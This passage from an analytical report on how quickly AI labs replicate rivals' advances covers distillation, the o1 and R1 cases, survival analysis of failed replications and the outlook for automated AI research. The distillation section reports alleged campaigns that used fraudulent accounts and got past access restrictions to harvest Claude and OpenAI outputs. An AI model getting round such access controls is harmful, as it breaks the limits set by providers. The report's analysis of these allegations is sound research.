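If hiring someone from another lab usually had no effect until several of their former colleagues had joined, the know-how would lie in the group. Comparing teams that moved together against groups of equally experienced people from different labs would also test this. If even a complete team with plenty of chips needed a year or more to regain its old level, the missing know-how would probably be in the software, data and records it had left behind.

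The cases so far best fit the view that many people inside a lab share the know-how. A group of them can rebuild most of it elsewhere in one to three years, and a company that already has the chips can do so in less than one. It is still unknown whether one person can carry the important part, because the labs have not published who joined when and which experiments changed as a result.

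## Copying a model's outputs instead of learning to build it

A lab that hires nobody from a rival can still benefit from what the rival's staff know, because some of their skill ends up in the model they trained. Anyone with access to that model can ask it thousands of questions and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it can produce a short lag even if the follower never learns how to build the original. Laboratories that wanted to copy the TEA laser could not do this, because studying a working laser's beam would not have helped them build another. A language model's output is text, which is what developers train language models on.

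### What the student learns from

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose that, partway through a solution, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "but" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1. Training adjusts the student to reduce

−[0.6 log p(so) + 0.3 log p(but) + 0.1 log p(wait)]

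where p is the student's own probability for each word. This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher produced. If it was "so", training reduces −log p(so), and the student learns nothing about the alternatives from that example. But the teacher will write "wait" in about one such place in ten, so with enough text the student learns to use each word at a similar rate. Epoch AI points out that this second method isn't strictly "distillation", but most people now use the term for both.

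Imitation gives a model much more to learn from than RL does. The mathematics solutions that DeepSeek used for distillation average 6,094 tokens, and the student gets a target for every token. Under RL, a model gets only one reward for a solution of that length. It also has to find the right answer by itself at least some of the time, whereas in distillation the teacher has already found it.

### Ten weeks to pass o1-preview

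The group that tried to reconstruct o1's method in *O1 Replication Journey* soon tried distillation as well. Huang, Zou and colleagues published the results in November 2024 as the second part of the series.

The researchers collected olympiad-level problems and kept those with numerical answers, which are easy to check. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the existing solutions to be longer and more detailed, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on the results to accustom it to long answers. Then they fine-tuned it again on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. They used no tree search, step-by-step grading or reinforcement learning. They did not fully disclose the distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

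| Model | AIME 2024, problems solved out of 30 | MATH, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 | 85.5% |
| Distilled 72-billion-parameter model | 13 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 | 90.0% |

Their earlier reconstruction had reached 47.0% on MATH, though with a model a tenth of the size. Judging by these scores alone, a university group seemed to have matched o1-preview in ten weeks.

The lead on AIME is a single problem, while chance alone gives a score of 12 out of 30 a standard deviation of about √(30 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 2.7 problems. It is also unclear how much of the score came from o1, because the comparison doesn't include the Alibaba model's score before distillation. One caption suggests that the teacher was o1-mini. If so, the distilled model solved only 13 problems, while its teacher solved 21.

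In a second experiment, the group fine-tuned a general-purpose model on about 5,000 of the distilled solutions and their Chinese translations. Three experts then rated its answers to 100 general requests, many of which involved planning, and found them clearly better than before. The model had learned careful reasoning habits but no new facts, and its score on one Chinese test of factual knowledge fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, partly because it had started making up results from search engines it did not have.

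Huang and colleagues were uneasy about how well this had worked. They warned that researchers were moving from asking "how it works" to asking "what works". If they only distilled, students would not learn to solve hard problems from first principles, and labs would not build the software and skills needed for the next advance. Huang's group expected those skills to be mainly in search, which R1 turned out not to need. Their general warning still seems right, because DeepSeek could make R1 thanks to its ability to run RL on a very large model, and collecting o1's answers would not have taught it how to do that.

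The group also suspected that many claimed replications of o1 were undisclosed distillation. It scored seven attempts, including two of its own, from 0 to 100 on how fully their developers had documented them. Moonshot's k0-math got 16, DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview 20 and Skywork o1 0, while the group gave its own work 76 and 79. The group designed its own scale, so the exact scores don't mean much, but the low scores show that outsiders couldn't tell how those companies had caught up.

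### R1 and its students

DeepSeek has published the most detailed results on distillation, using R1 as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for six students, all open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples without RL. DeepSeek reports ordinary fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI describes it as distillation with full probabilities. Because the training used only text, the results are a fair guide to what an outsider could do with another company's model, if that model shows its reasoning.

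| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The other two students were built from Meta's Llama models. The one with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, lower than the Qwen student with less than half as many, so a student's earlier training matters as well as its size.

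DeepSeek's RL run on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without distillation, reached 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 training steps, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. The student also scored 7 points higher on science and 17 points higher on programming. The ByteDance team later raised the RL score on AIME to 50% with an improved recipe, still far below the student's score.

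Making the student was very cheap by comparison with building a large model. The examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all, so one pass through them takes about

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about one four-thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher and the base model, but a follower who distils doesn't have to train the teacher.

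A group with no RL experience could therefore have beaten a very experienced team by more than 20 points just by fine-tuning on someone else's data. When a suitable teacher model is available, equal scores are poor evidence that two groups have equal know-how.

### A soft ceiling

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, and all of R1's students did score below R1. But the limit isn't strict, because a developer can discard the teacher's mistakes before training the student. DeepSeek did this while making R1. It kept only the correct solutions from an intermediate version that scored 74.0% on AIME, then fine-tuned the original base model on them together with other data. The resulting model scored 78.1%. A student can also learn from several teachers or improve through its own RL. DeepSeek expects that RL would have raised its students' scores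 substantially, but left that work to others.

A more serious limitation is that the gains are narrow. On AIME, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would earn about 25%, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. Its programming score was about half of GPT-4o's. Training on long calculations evidently helps a small model with competition problems, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store little knowledge of chemistry. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

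Distillation also works less well for agents, which have to act in many different environments and recover from their own mistakes. A student model that only copies a stronger model's successes may never see the errors it tends to make itself. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks that good reasoning across many environments usually requires large-scale RL, so a follower still has to build the environments and run the training. A frontier model can still help by grading the student's attempts or writing new tasks.

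### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute distillation saves a follower vary widely by test. Judging by models distilled from R1, the saving in pretraining compute is several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on MATH. The MATH figure covers one narrow skill, so it is weak evidence of the saving for a general-purpose model.

Two other cases cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by their speed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time,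 although the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall.

Epoch AI concludes from this, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not enough to close its tenfold gap with the leaders. The evidence is weak because one case measures tokens and another parameters, and neither involves a company training on a rival's outputs. OpenAI could also use its own models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, so its mini models may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

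### What the American companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
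| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of tools by agents |

Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using network addresses, account data and in some cases information from other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

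Anthropic can see who sent requests to its models, though it has not published the records that would let outsiders check this part of its accusation. It can't see what the accused companies then trained on, or how much their models improved as a result. It nevertheless claims, without giving a measurement, that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and uses this claim to argue that those controls work better than they seem to.

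The three totals differ so much that "distillation by Chinese labs" may be misleading as a single explanation. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, more than twenty times what DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, a third of what it used to train those models. That could help with a particular skill, such as grading answers, but it is a small amount for a company that pretrains its models on trillions of tokens.

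According to Just Security, OpenAI made similar claims that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to get past its access restrictions and systematically collect its models' outputs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expected abilities acquired this way to prove fragile as companies got better at detecting distillation. He conceded that the copies do not match the American models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

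In September, a joint advisory from three American security agencies went further, accusing six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns and calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that developers everywhere distil, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's (2026) *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence.

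Chinese researchers have described some distillation from American models in their own papers, so that much is undisputed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored them before training smaller Qwen models. These documents show that distillation is common in China, but not that the leading Chinese models depend on it.

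An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI mentions evidence that doesn't depend on either side's word. Every model overuses certain words and phrases, and researchers can compare these to guess which models learned from which. Some comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how far to trust the method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on text generated by DeepSeek's models.

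### Whether R1 needed o1's outputs

The three agencies allege that DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1 and V3. If DeepSeek took R1's reasoning from o1, the 130 days between the two models would show very little about how hard o1's method was to find.

The agencies' list of sources doesn't support that reading. It names twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and o1 isn't one of them. Eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1, and two of those eight, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. Before R1's release, DeepSeek could have used at most the four GPT-4 models on the list, none of which is a reasoning model. The agencies may be counting later versions of R1 and V3 under the original names. In that case the allegation could be true of the revised R1 of May 2025 without explaining the original.

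According to DeepSeek's published account, the reasoning examples used to train R1 came only from DeepSeek's own models. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek had much less to copy than R1 later provided for models trained on its outputs.

V3's base model may still have picked up some knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly, because the web pages in its pretraining data included answers those models wrote. DeepSeek says their inclusion was unintentional. But its statement covers only pretraining, and R1 was also trained on some of V3's fine-tuning data.

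To check whether RL could work without any such exposure to reasoning models, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after Alibaba trained the model, it scored 18.1% against 4.6%. The base model can't have learned from o1's answers, so RL alone must have produced the improvement. This shows that the core of the method works without o1's outputs, though the model was small, its scores were far below R1's, and its original training data could still have included text from GPT-4.

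This makes it fairly unlikely that DeepSeek would have needed much longer than 130 days without access to o1. DeepSeek benefited from knowing that o1 existed, and perhaps from GPT-4 answers that had been spreading across the web for years, but probably not from copying o1's reasoning. The evidence comes largely from DeepSeek, which has an interest in this conclusion. But other groups have since used their own software and an open base model to reproduce the main finding, that RL on final answers produces long reasoning.

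### How long the lag would be without frontier outputs

Distillation may matter more for the four-month average lag of 2026 than it did for R1. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Those 37 days were too short to pretrain a large model on the data but long enough to fine-tune one. If the allegation is true, distillation may have shortened the final stage of Moonshot's training by weeks without replacing the earlier stages.

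Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved gives a rough idea of the effect on the lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and otherwise equal methods, should be 17 to 20 months behind if its compute stays constant. Suppose that distillation makes it three times as efficient, as an example of a several-fold saving. Its effective disadvantage then shrinks from 10 to about 3.3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, the lag is

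12 × log 3.3 / log 4 ≈ 10 months

or 9 months if it falls fivefold. Losing the outputs would therefore add 8 to 10 months. It would add only 4 or 5 if the follower's compute were also growing fourfold a year. On these assumptions, a lag of four months would become one of 8 to 14.

This estimate is probably too high. Anthropic says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models, so the leaders get part of the threefold saving too. A follower that lost access could also replace some of the data by running more RL or paying people to write examples. Either would take money and time, but perhaps less than 8 months.

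The calculation also suggests that distillation can't fully explain the short lag. Even with a threefold saving, the follower should be 9 or 10 months behind, which is close to the lag on private benchmarks but more than twice Epoch AI's four-month average. Either the open developers have good methods of their own or their public scores overstate their models' abilities, and both are probably true to some extent.

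Withheld models offer a partial test of how much followers depend on distillation, because a follower can't distil a model it can't use. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos was announced. Withholding the model therefore doesn't seem to have delayed followers by much. But GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos, and Z.ai could have distilled other models. Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, was on sale from June, and the agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year.

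An open developer could test this directly by training the same model twice, with and without frontier outputs, and reporting the difference on private benchmarks. No company has published such a test. If American labs block large-scale distillation, the next best evidence would be the lag on private tests over the following year, although new limits on chip sales could also lengthen it.

Blocking the copying of closed models' outputs would mainly slow the first open developer that catches up. Since R1's release, anyone has been able to collect complete chains of reasoning from a model they can download, which OpenAI never allowed with o1. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models, without needing a closed one. Later developers can do the same as long as somebody releases a strong open model.

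## Rivals who were already close, and attempts that failed

DeepSeek probably did not copy o1's reasoning, but it had already done some of the work when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It had published the RL algorithm behind R1 seven months earlier. A lag can be measured accurately and still mislead if the follower did much of the work before the leader's announcement. Lags can also mislead because they can be measured only for groups that succeeded.

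### What DeepSeek already knew

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). They took a programming model with 7 billion parameters, trained it further, mostly on mathematical web pages, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. RL then raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Eight of the paper's eleven authors later became core contributors to R1, and a ninth, who signed as Y. Wu, probably did too. Much of V3, R1's base model, also predates o1. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) traces V3's memory-saving attention method to an earlier DeepSeek paper, along with DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token.

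The RL runs themselves were quite different.

| | DeepSeekMath (February 2024) | R1-Zero (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on solutions | 671 billion parameters, no fine-tuning |
| Source of the reward | a trained reward model | fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |

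The limit on answer length probably matters most. A model that has to finish within 1,024 tokens has little room to check its work and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled that model's limit at step 8,200. With a 1,024-token limit, Shao and colleagues could not have seen long reasoning emerge in February 2024, however good their algorithm was.

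Their results also gave DeepSeek little reason to expect R1. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rewarding individual steps worked better than rewarding only the final answer. RL also seemed to teach the model nothing new. It improved the score when the model's most common answer had to be right, but not when one right answer in several attempts was enough. If a model solves a problem in 20 of 64 attempts and RL raises that to 40, a majority vote is more likely to be right, but the model could already solve the problem. Shao and colleagues planned to try tree search next and wanted better process reward models. In early 2024, DeepSeek leaned towards methods that other groups would try without success that autumn.

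How much R1 owes to o1 depends on when DeepSeek changed its mind, which it has not said. The algorithm, most of the team and much of the base model's design owe nothing to o1. The decision to let answers grow very long and use a lot of compute for RL may owe it a lot, because OpenAI pointed towards both in its post. Either way, the 130 days cover only the last part of DeepSeek's work on R1, which took more than 11 months counting from the GRPO paper.

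### Discoveries that were due anyway

The sociologist Robert Merton studied multiple discovery, in which people make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1961 he described 264 cases he and Elinor Barber had examined in detail. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51 cases, and nine in 2 cases. Merton believed that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries with a single known author would have had others if news of the first discovery had not stopped rivals from finishing. His collection can't show how common the pattern is, because it contains only discoveries made by more than one person or group.

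If several labs are close to the same result, lags will be short even if nobody learns anything from the first success. Imagine five labs working separately, each equally likely to finish at any time in a two-year period. For n labs and a period of T months, the average gap between one finish and the next is

T / (n + 1) = 24 / 6 = 4 months

That is about the lag between o1 and R1, with no copying at all.

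Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Both companies had already seen OpenAI's o1, so although the timing looks like a multiple discovery, it doesn't show that either would have developed a reasoning model without o1.

Rethink Priorities doubts that multiple discovery played much of a part in GPT-3. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have needed about six months to develop a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1 month, which would mean a rival was almost there already, to 18 months, which would mean publication made a great difference.

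### Why the same news helps some groups more

The business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to recognise, absorb and use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows. They called this ability absorptive capacity. In their account, doing research gives a firm its own results and also makes other people's results easier for it to use.

Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with spending data from 318 American firms. In some industries, the useful outside knowledge came from basic science, which is harder to apply than work in applied fields. More of this knowledge generally went with a larger increase in firms' own research spending. Cohen and Levinthal inferred that the firms were paying for the ability to learn. The evidence is indirect because it measures the firms' spending rather than how quickly they learned.

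If multiple discovery explains short lags, an announcement should barely change when a rival finishes. If absorptive capacity explains them, the announcement should speed up groups with related experience and do much less for others. Cottier's work on GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities gives a small example. He estimates that the lack of open-source training code delayed Meta's OPT project by two weeks and EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, by two months. He thinks Meta's greater resources and talent probably explain the difference. Both figures are best guesses with wide margins of error.

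R1 fits the idea of absorptive capacity fairly well. Everyone could read OpenAI's post, but DeepSeek had been doing RL on mathematics for most of a year and got much more out of it than groups that were new to the subject. ByteDance's *DAPO* team had similar experience. If this explanation is right, the 130-day lag is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would have needed.

### Counting the groups that are still trying

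In a hypothetical case, ten groups set out on the same day to match a result. Two succeed, after 4 and 7 months, and the other eight are still trying at month 12. People would quote the average time to success, 5.5 months, even though 80% of the groups don't have the result.

All we know about the other eight is that each needs more than 12 months. Statisticians call an observation of this kind right-censored. Dropping the censored groups makes replication look faster than it is. Even if all eight succeeded the moment month 12 ended, the average would be

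(4 + 7 + 8 × 12) / 10 = 10.7 months

or nearly twice as long.

A survival curve includes unfinished attempts by showing the share of groups still without the result at each date. The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive.

| Month | Groups still trying beforehand | Successes | Share without the result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
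| 12 | 8 | 0 | 80% |

The curve never falls to 50%, so the median lag is unknown, except that it is longer than 12 months.

Groups that give up are harder to deal with. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw the curve, multiplies the share by (1 − d/n) at each success, where d is the number of groups succeeding and n the number still in the running. If four of the eight unsuccessful groups had quit in month 5, only five groups would remain in month 7, and the share without the result would be

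(1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 72%

instead of 80%. Replication now looks easier because some groups quit. The method assumes that the groups that left would have done as well as those that stayed, but groups often quit because the work is going badly.

Replication lag is usually measured to the fastest success rather than the average one, so it falls as more groups try, even if none of them is any better at the work. A group with a 2% chance of succeeding in any given month will need 50 months on average. With ten such groups, the first success will take an average of five or six months, and with fifty, less than two.

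Drawing this curve for o1 would require a list of every group that tried to match it and when each one started. The review by Zeng and colleagues is the closest thing to such a list, but it leaves out the Chinese companies that did best.

### One man and 255 papers

The best data on failed attempts come from ordinary machine-learning research. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports trying to reproduce 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. He usually counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%) and failed with 93.

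Raff wrote to authors with questions about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%), but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced 139 of the 205 papers he didn't ask about (68%), compared with 23 of the 50 he did, so the papers he asked about were probably harder than average. The higher success rate after a reply may not be due entirely to what the reply said. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. Still, an author can only put into an email what can be put into words, so much of what these papers lacked was probably unreported detail and not tacit knowledge. This fits Raff's recollection that the causes of failure included unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings.

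Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. This result is more worrying for anyone trying to copy a frontier model. He suggests that cluster software was less mature, or that the papers left out details such as how the authors had connected the machines and scheduled the work.

Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, examined how long the same papers had taken him to reproduce. He could establish the time from starting work to finishing the code for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days, and the mean was 218.8 days because some papers took years. If these 90 are typical, he reproduced about 81 papers in less than two months each, which is half of his successes but only 32% of the papers he tried.

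He had no record of the time he spent on the 93 failures, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. Assuming 53.5 days instead led to similar conclusions. In his model, at any given moment a paper he could implement after one reading was about 4.5 times as likely to succeed as the baseline, while one that took six or more readings was about a quarter as likely. Difficult methods take more readings however well the authors explain them, so clear writing may not account for all of this difference.

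Raff warns that these results depend on one person's skills and interests, and that the times include long breaks. Nearly all the work was also tiny by the standards of language models. The finding most likely to carry over is that replication times are very uneven, with many attempts succeeding quickly, a few taking years and a large share never succeeding.

### EleutherAI stops at 20 billion parameters

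EleutherAI wanted to make an open copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, agreed to supply the GPUs for free. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank the company publicly, publish the weights and make a smaller version that would be easier to run.

In February 2022, about 20 months after GPT-3, the group released a model with 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe it as the largest model of its type with public weights at the time, as far as they knew. EleutherAI had trained it on about 400 billion tokens, which comes to

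6 × 20 billion × 400 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

or about 15% of the compute for GPT-3. It never trained the full-sized model.

It is open to dispute whether EleutherAI couldn't continue or no longer wanted to. Rethink Priorities lists the project as a failed replication attempt, and EleutherAI's own history contains plenty of evidence for this. A global chip shortage delayed the project for months. When the cluster was ready, the volunteers needed two weeks to get its network running properly, and the training run crashed more than once because they forgot to clear space for saved copies of the model. After the release, several leaders left for paid jobs. EleutherAI explains that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

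EleutherAI wanted a large model only so that researchers could study one. By the end of 2022, other groups had released several larger open models, including one the size of GPT-3, so EleutherAI decided it was free to do that research.

The order of events suggests that ability was the bigger problem. The group's leaders were already leaving in the spring, before it regrouped later in the year and concluded that it no longer needed to build large models. It had too few chips at first, and later it had no way to keep its people. Technical knowledge was not the main thing it lacked, since two of its members went on to work at OpenAI.

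The statistics depend heavily on why EleutherAI stopped. Cottier knew of only two groups that had explicitly tried to copy GPT-3, EleutherAI and Meta. If EleutherAI stopped because it no longer needed the model, its attempt is censored at 20 months. Meta is then the only group left when it succeeds in month 23, and the survival curve drops to zero, as if every group that kept going would succeed by then. If EleutherAI stopped because it couldn't go on, half the groups failed. Meta's OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. That is right at the cut-off Rethink Priorities chose, so a slightly stricter one would leave no successes.

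### Comparisons that would isolate one factor

Real cases nearly always differ in several ways at once. To find out where know-how resides, researchers need cases that differ in only one.

| Comparison | What it would isolate | Closest existing case |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, different compute | compute | Boltz-1 used about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's training compute, but a different team made it |
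| Same compute, different teams | the team's skill | DeepSeek and ByteDance applied RL to the same base model, but not with the same data, settings or amount of training |
| Same team, new institution | the institution | Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, but their budget and the state of the field also changed |
| Same institution, new team | the people | Meta after its 2025 hiring, but it also reorganised and bought more chips |
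| Same paper, with and without the authors' help | details missing from the paper | Raff's emails, but the authors chose whether to reply |

All of these methods have flaws, but comparing different teams on equal compute would probably be the easiest to do properly. An organiser could give ten teams the R1 paper, the same base model and the same number of GPU-hours, register all of them at the start, and publish every result, including the failures. Raff has proposed that reproduction challenges record how much time each participant spends and how experienced they are. He estimates that repeating his whole study with 125 people would take about a thousand years of work. A trial of one paper over a few months would need a tiny fraction of that.

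## What the lags imply for automating AI research

An AI system that can do AI research can help build its successor, which may then do the research better. If progress keeps speeding up this way, people call the result an intelligence explosion. Replication lags are evidence about how likely that is, because an automated researcher would presumably need whatever a follower needs to match an advance.

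Much depends on the slowest step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems take 12 months to double compute efficiency, and that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. However many doublings follow, all of them together take less than

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Something would stop this in practice, but progress could become extremely fast first. If each doubling also requires a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, ten doublings take at least 30 months. The three views of where know-how resides differ on which steps would stay slow.

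### Three inferences from the lags

If know-how is mostly in published texts, a model that has read them has most of what an AI researcher needs, provided it can apply what it has read and use experiments to work out what labs leave unpublished. Boltz-1, the graduate students' copy of AlphaFold 3, is encouraging evidence that this can be done. But the groups that failed to match o1 in the autumn of 2024 had also read the relevant papers and picked the wrong method, and an AI could have done the same.

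If compute is the main constraint, a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, and the supply of chips would limit their progress. This assumes that ideas are already plentiful and that experiments can't be made to use much less compute. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that this was equivalent to working four times faster at everything. If it was, the group's best guess is that AI progress would go only 1.75 times faster. Since 1.75 is about 4^0.4, the same relationship would imply that a tenfold speed-up in labour makes progress about 10^0.4, or 2.5, times faster.

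The weakest part of the compute argument is the assumption that experiments require a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI uses about 90% of its research compute for things other than final training runs, so an AI with better judgement about what to try could save a lot of compute. R1's small training budget shows how large such savings can be.

If know-how lies in the practice of teams, automating the tasks of single researchers leaves much of the work undone. Somebody still has to decide which experiments matter, settle disagreements and notice when two groups' changes conflict. Suppose that agents do 80% of a lab's work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before. The whole then goes

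1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times faster

and even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times faster. This argument needs AI systems to be slow at learning the remaining 20%. The lags give some reason to doubt that, because outsiders such as ByteDance's *DAPO* team and Meta's new unit acquired the practice they needed within months. If AI systems learn no more slowly than people, team practice might delay an explosion by a year or two, but it wouldn't prevent one.

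### Following and going first

All three inferences have the same gap. The lags measure how long outsiders take to follow a leader, but an AI system improving the world's best model has no leader to follow.

The first group has no rival's success to give it a reason to continue after several failures, and it has to work through all the wrong approaches, most of which outsiders never hear about. A short lag therefore makes going first look easier than it is, and nobody knows by how much. In Mansfield's study of ordinary industries, imitation took 70% as long as the original development on average, which would mean that going first takes only about 1.4 times as long as imitating, but there is no comparable figure for reasoning models.

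The lags are better evidence about how automated research would spread. If agents become good at reproducing results before they become good at finding new ones, trailing labs should benefit early, and lags should shrink even if the frontier moves no faster. If a lab kept strong agents to itself, lags would grow. So it matters whether agents can reproduce results, find new ones, or both, and researchers have begun to test the two abilities separately.

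### Agents that reproduce papers

*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, gave AI agents 20 recent papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to write the code for each paper from scratch, without seeing the original code, and run it to reproduce the paper's results.

Few attempts succeed or fail completely, so the test awards partial credit. The papers' authors helped to write a marking scheme for each paper, which divides the work into small requirements that an agent either meets or doesn't. There are 8,316 of these in all. The requirements form a tree, and the score at each branching point is the weighted average of the scores below it. If an agent meets half the requirements in a part with weight 2 and all of them in a part with weight 1, it gets

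(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3 ≈ 67%

A language model does the marking.

The best agent on PaperBench, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while an agent using o1 scored 26.6%. The agents were ahead of the people at first, then stopped improving. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited two of the PaperBench agents to an hour each because longer runs had made so little difference. That later study used a lighter version of the test, which checks the code without running it.

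PaperBench thanks the original authors in its acknowledgements for clarifying their methods and sharing additional materials, so a careful reader evidently needed more than the published text to say what a full replication should contain. As with Raff's emails, the authors could put what was missing into words.

### A race to train a small model

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the work of a frontier lab, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds.

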